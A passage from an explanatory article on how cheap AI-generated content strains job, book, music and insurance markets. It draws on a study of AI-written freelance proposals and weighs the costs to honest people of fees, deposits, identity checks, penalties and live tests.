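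The researchers had an AI model score each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely it addressed the particular job. Proposals that a worker had copied almost word for word from an earlier application got no credit for tailoring. The website also recorded how long each worker spent between opening the job description and applying, which was a minute and a half on average before ChatGPT. Workers who spent longer wrote more closely tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to get five stars for the finished job.

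In April 2023 the website introduced a tool that writes proposals with AI. The changes were large:

| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of a proposal | 5.2 | 7.5, or 11.9 with the website's AI tool |
| Value of a better proposal, as an equivalent cut in the worker's price | $26 | $15 |
| Value of a better reputation score, measured in the same way | $28 | $46 |
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
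| Share of applications from workers whom nobody had hired before | 13% | 21% |

"Better" here means one standard deviation higher. The scores and dollar values in the last column come from jobs posted after late March 2024, once employers had time to adjust.

Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower. A high score also stopped predicting a five-star result, while the time a worker spent still predicted one. Employers could see the proposal but not the time spent on it, so they had lost the useful information. Scores varied more than before, but employers could no longer learn much about a worker from the differences.

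To estimate the effect on who gets hired, Galdin and Silbert modelled the market as it was before ChatGPT and then removed the proposals. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to need higher pay, so they lost out when employers had little to compare except prices. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers were hardly affected, because lower wages made up for weaker workers. The total gains from hiring fell by 1%.

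The hiring effects are therefore simulated, not observed. They describe a market where employers learn nothing from proposals, but in 2024 real employers still gave proposals some weight. The result may not carry over to jobs that last for years, where interviews matter more and a bad hire does more harm. The change in what employers valued is direct evidence, but by then they may also have been hiring for somewhat different work.

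An employer can look for the same warning sign in its own records by checking whether the applicants with the best letters still become the best workers. If they don't, the letters no longer help it choose whom to hire, whether or not anyone can prove that AI wrote them. Galdin and Silbert suggest screening methods that AI cannot game, or short trial jobs that let employers judge workers by what they do. They also expect AI to improve letters in less crowded markets, where applicants have more reason to explain which jobs would suit them than to make themselves look as good as possible.

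### Books that took nobody any time

A 200-page guidebook used to take months to write, which suggested that the author had at least spent time on the subject. An AI system can now produce 200 pages in minutes, so the seller needs very few buyers to profit. Those buyers may not find out the advice is wrong until they follow it.

Some of these books are plainly fraudulent. In August 2023 the American writer Jane Friedman found several books on Amazon under her name that she had not written. She believed AI had produced them. The seller could use her reputation to signal quality for free. Other sellers put an invented expert's name on the cover.

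The scale of the fraud is much less certain for books than for music. Dibia's study of critical Amazon reviews measures readers' suspicions and covers only bestsellers, which rarely include the worst books. Some of those reviewers found signs such as leftover chatbot replies. Buyers can also look for a long list of titles by one author on unrelated subjects, all published within a few weeks.

In September 2023 Amazon limited self-publishers to three new titles a day. It also began requiring them to disclose AI-generated content to the company, though not to shoppers. The limit still allows more than a thousand books a year, whereas the Authors Guild normally lets an author put its human-made mark on ten. Amazon's limit prevents the largest mass uploads, but it doesn't stop someone from publishing a single dangerous guide to wild mushrooms.

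### Fraud, undisclosed AI use and volume

These markets have three problems that need different responses. The first is fraud, which means lying to get money. The second is undisclosed use of AI, which may not break any law or contract. The third is volume, because a large number of honest submissions can overwhelm the people who sort them.

| | Fraud | Lawful use of AI that nobody mentions | Volume |
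|---|---|---|---|
| Music | Bots play songs to collect royalties | A listener enjoys a song without knowing that AI made it | Tens of thousands of new tracks a day that hardly anyone plays |
| Claims | A photo shows damage that never happened | A driver has AI describe a real accident clearly | Many more small but genuine claims |
| Jobs | An applicant invents experience | An applicant has AI write a truthful letter | 63 applications for a job instead of 29 |
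| Books | A seller uses another writer's name | A sound guidebook does not mention AI | Thousands of similar guides on one subject |

Confusing AI use with fraud leads to bad rules. A ban on AI letters would punish truthful applicants and do nothing about invented experience. Deezer's removal of unplayed AI tracks saves storage and reduces clutter, but a track that nobody plays takes no royalties from anyone. Only the figures on fake plays measure fraud, since 90,000 tracks a day is a measure of volume.

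An AI detector helps with the middle column and much less with the other two. Even a perfect detector would not show an insurer whether a real photo is of last week's crash or an older one.

### What the responses cost honest people

Every response makes cheating more expensive, and most also make honest participation more expensive for somebody:

| Response | What it needs in order to work | Honest people who bear most of the cost |
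|---|---|---|
| Submission fee | A small profit on each fake | Newcomers with little money or a small audience |
| Refundable deposit | A later check that cheats usually fail | People who cannot spare the cash, or who fail by mistake |
| Delayed payment | Fakes that cost something to make or use | People who live from one payment to the next |
| Limit per person | A way to stop one person from posing as many | Prolific makers, and small firms that submit for others |
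| Identity check | Cheats who depend on false or multiple names | Anonymous writers, and people without the usual documents |
| Live test or inspection | Enough skilled staff | People with little free time, or who perform badly under pressure |
| Penalty | A cheat whom a court can find and who has something to lose | Anyone falsely accused |

A fee works best against cheats who need thousands of submissions. If Smith had 50,000 songs, each earned about $24 a year, so an annual fee of $25 a song would have made the scheme unprofitable. With fewer songs, he would have needed more plays for each, and the extra plays would have been easier to spot. But at half a cent a play, an honest musician would need 5,000 plays per song a year to earn the fee back, and many beginners never get that many.

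A fee for job letters is hard to set. In the earlier example, AI cut the cost of a letter to 0.50 for the good programmer and 2 for the weak one, and each stood to gain 15. Only a fee between 13 and 14.50 would deter just the weak programmer, and no employer knows these costs that precisely.

A refundable deposit leaves much more room for error if a test follows. Suppose good programmers fail the test 10% of the time and weak ones 70%, and anyone who fails loses the deposit. Any deposit between about 19 and 145 then deters weak programmers but not good ones. With a deposit of 20, applying costs a good programmer 2.50 on average and a weak one 16, including their time. Without the test, both would get their money back equally often. Even so, asking job seekers for deposits is risky, since fake employers could also ask for them and keep the money.

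Delayed payment gives the payer time to find the fraud, but it only denies the cheat his gain. If a fake refund claim for 50 costs nothing to make and the shop catches 80% of fakes, each attempt earns the cheat 10 on average. To deter him, the shop would have to make him lose more than 12.50 each time it caught him. Streaming bots are different because their accounts cost money. If an account costs 12 a month and would collect 20 in royalties, the fraudster loses money once the service catches more than 40% of accounts before it pays. This is a good argument for Deezer's policy of removing fake plays from the royalty pool, even though the songs cost almost nothing to make.

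Identity checks make limits harder to evade and help against "ghost brokers", who sell fake or invalid car insurance. Insurance Journal's *Insurance Fraud in UK Topped £1B in 2024* (2025) quotes an industry executive who wants to stop fraudsters when they apply, without delaying honest customers. But confirming a driver's name doesn't verify anything about her car, and it does little to stop real customers from exaggerating real accidents, the type of fraud that Aviva found growing.

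Penalties put almost no burden on honest people if courts get the facts right, but they come slowly. Smith's scheme ran from 2017 to 2024, and he pleaded guilty in March 2026. The US Department of Justice announced his 18-month sentence that October in *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026), calling the case its first criminal prosecution of AI-assisted streaming fraud. Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years, according to Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026). He also agreed to forfeit about $8.1 million, as Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million* reports. That is roughly what prosecutors say he collected, so the forfeiture mostly returns the money and the prison term is the main deterrent. Prosecutors are unlikely to spend years pursuing someone who made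 $500 from fake refunds.

Many businesses respond more cheaply by trusting people with a track record. Employers on Freelancer.com gave more weight to reputation once proposals became less informative. According to the newsletter AI Musicpreneur, Deezer gives double weit in its royalty payments to artists with at least 1,000 plays a month from 500 different listeners. A track record takes time to fake, but honest beginners don't have one. It can also be a poor guide to ability. In Galdin and Silbert's model, reputation, country and speed of applying together explained only about 3% of the differences between workers.

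Live tests are fairer to beginners because they measure what a person can do now. But testing 63 applicants for fifteen minutes each would take an employer almost 16 hours, for a job that pays about $108, so the employer can realistically test perhaps three or four. Choosing them by reputation would shut beginners out again, so the employer could reserve one place for an applicant drawn at random from those without a record.
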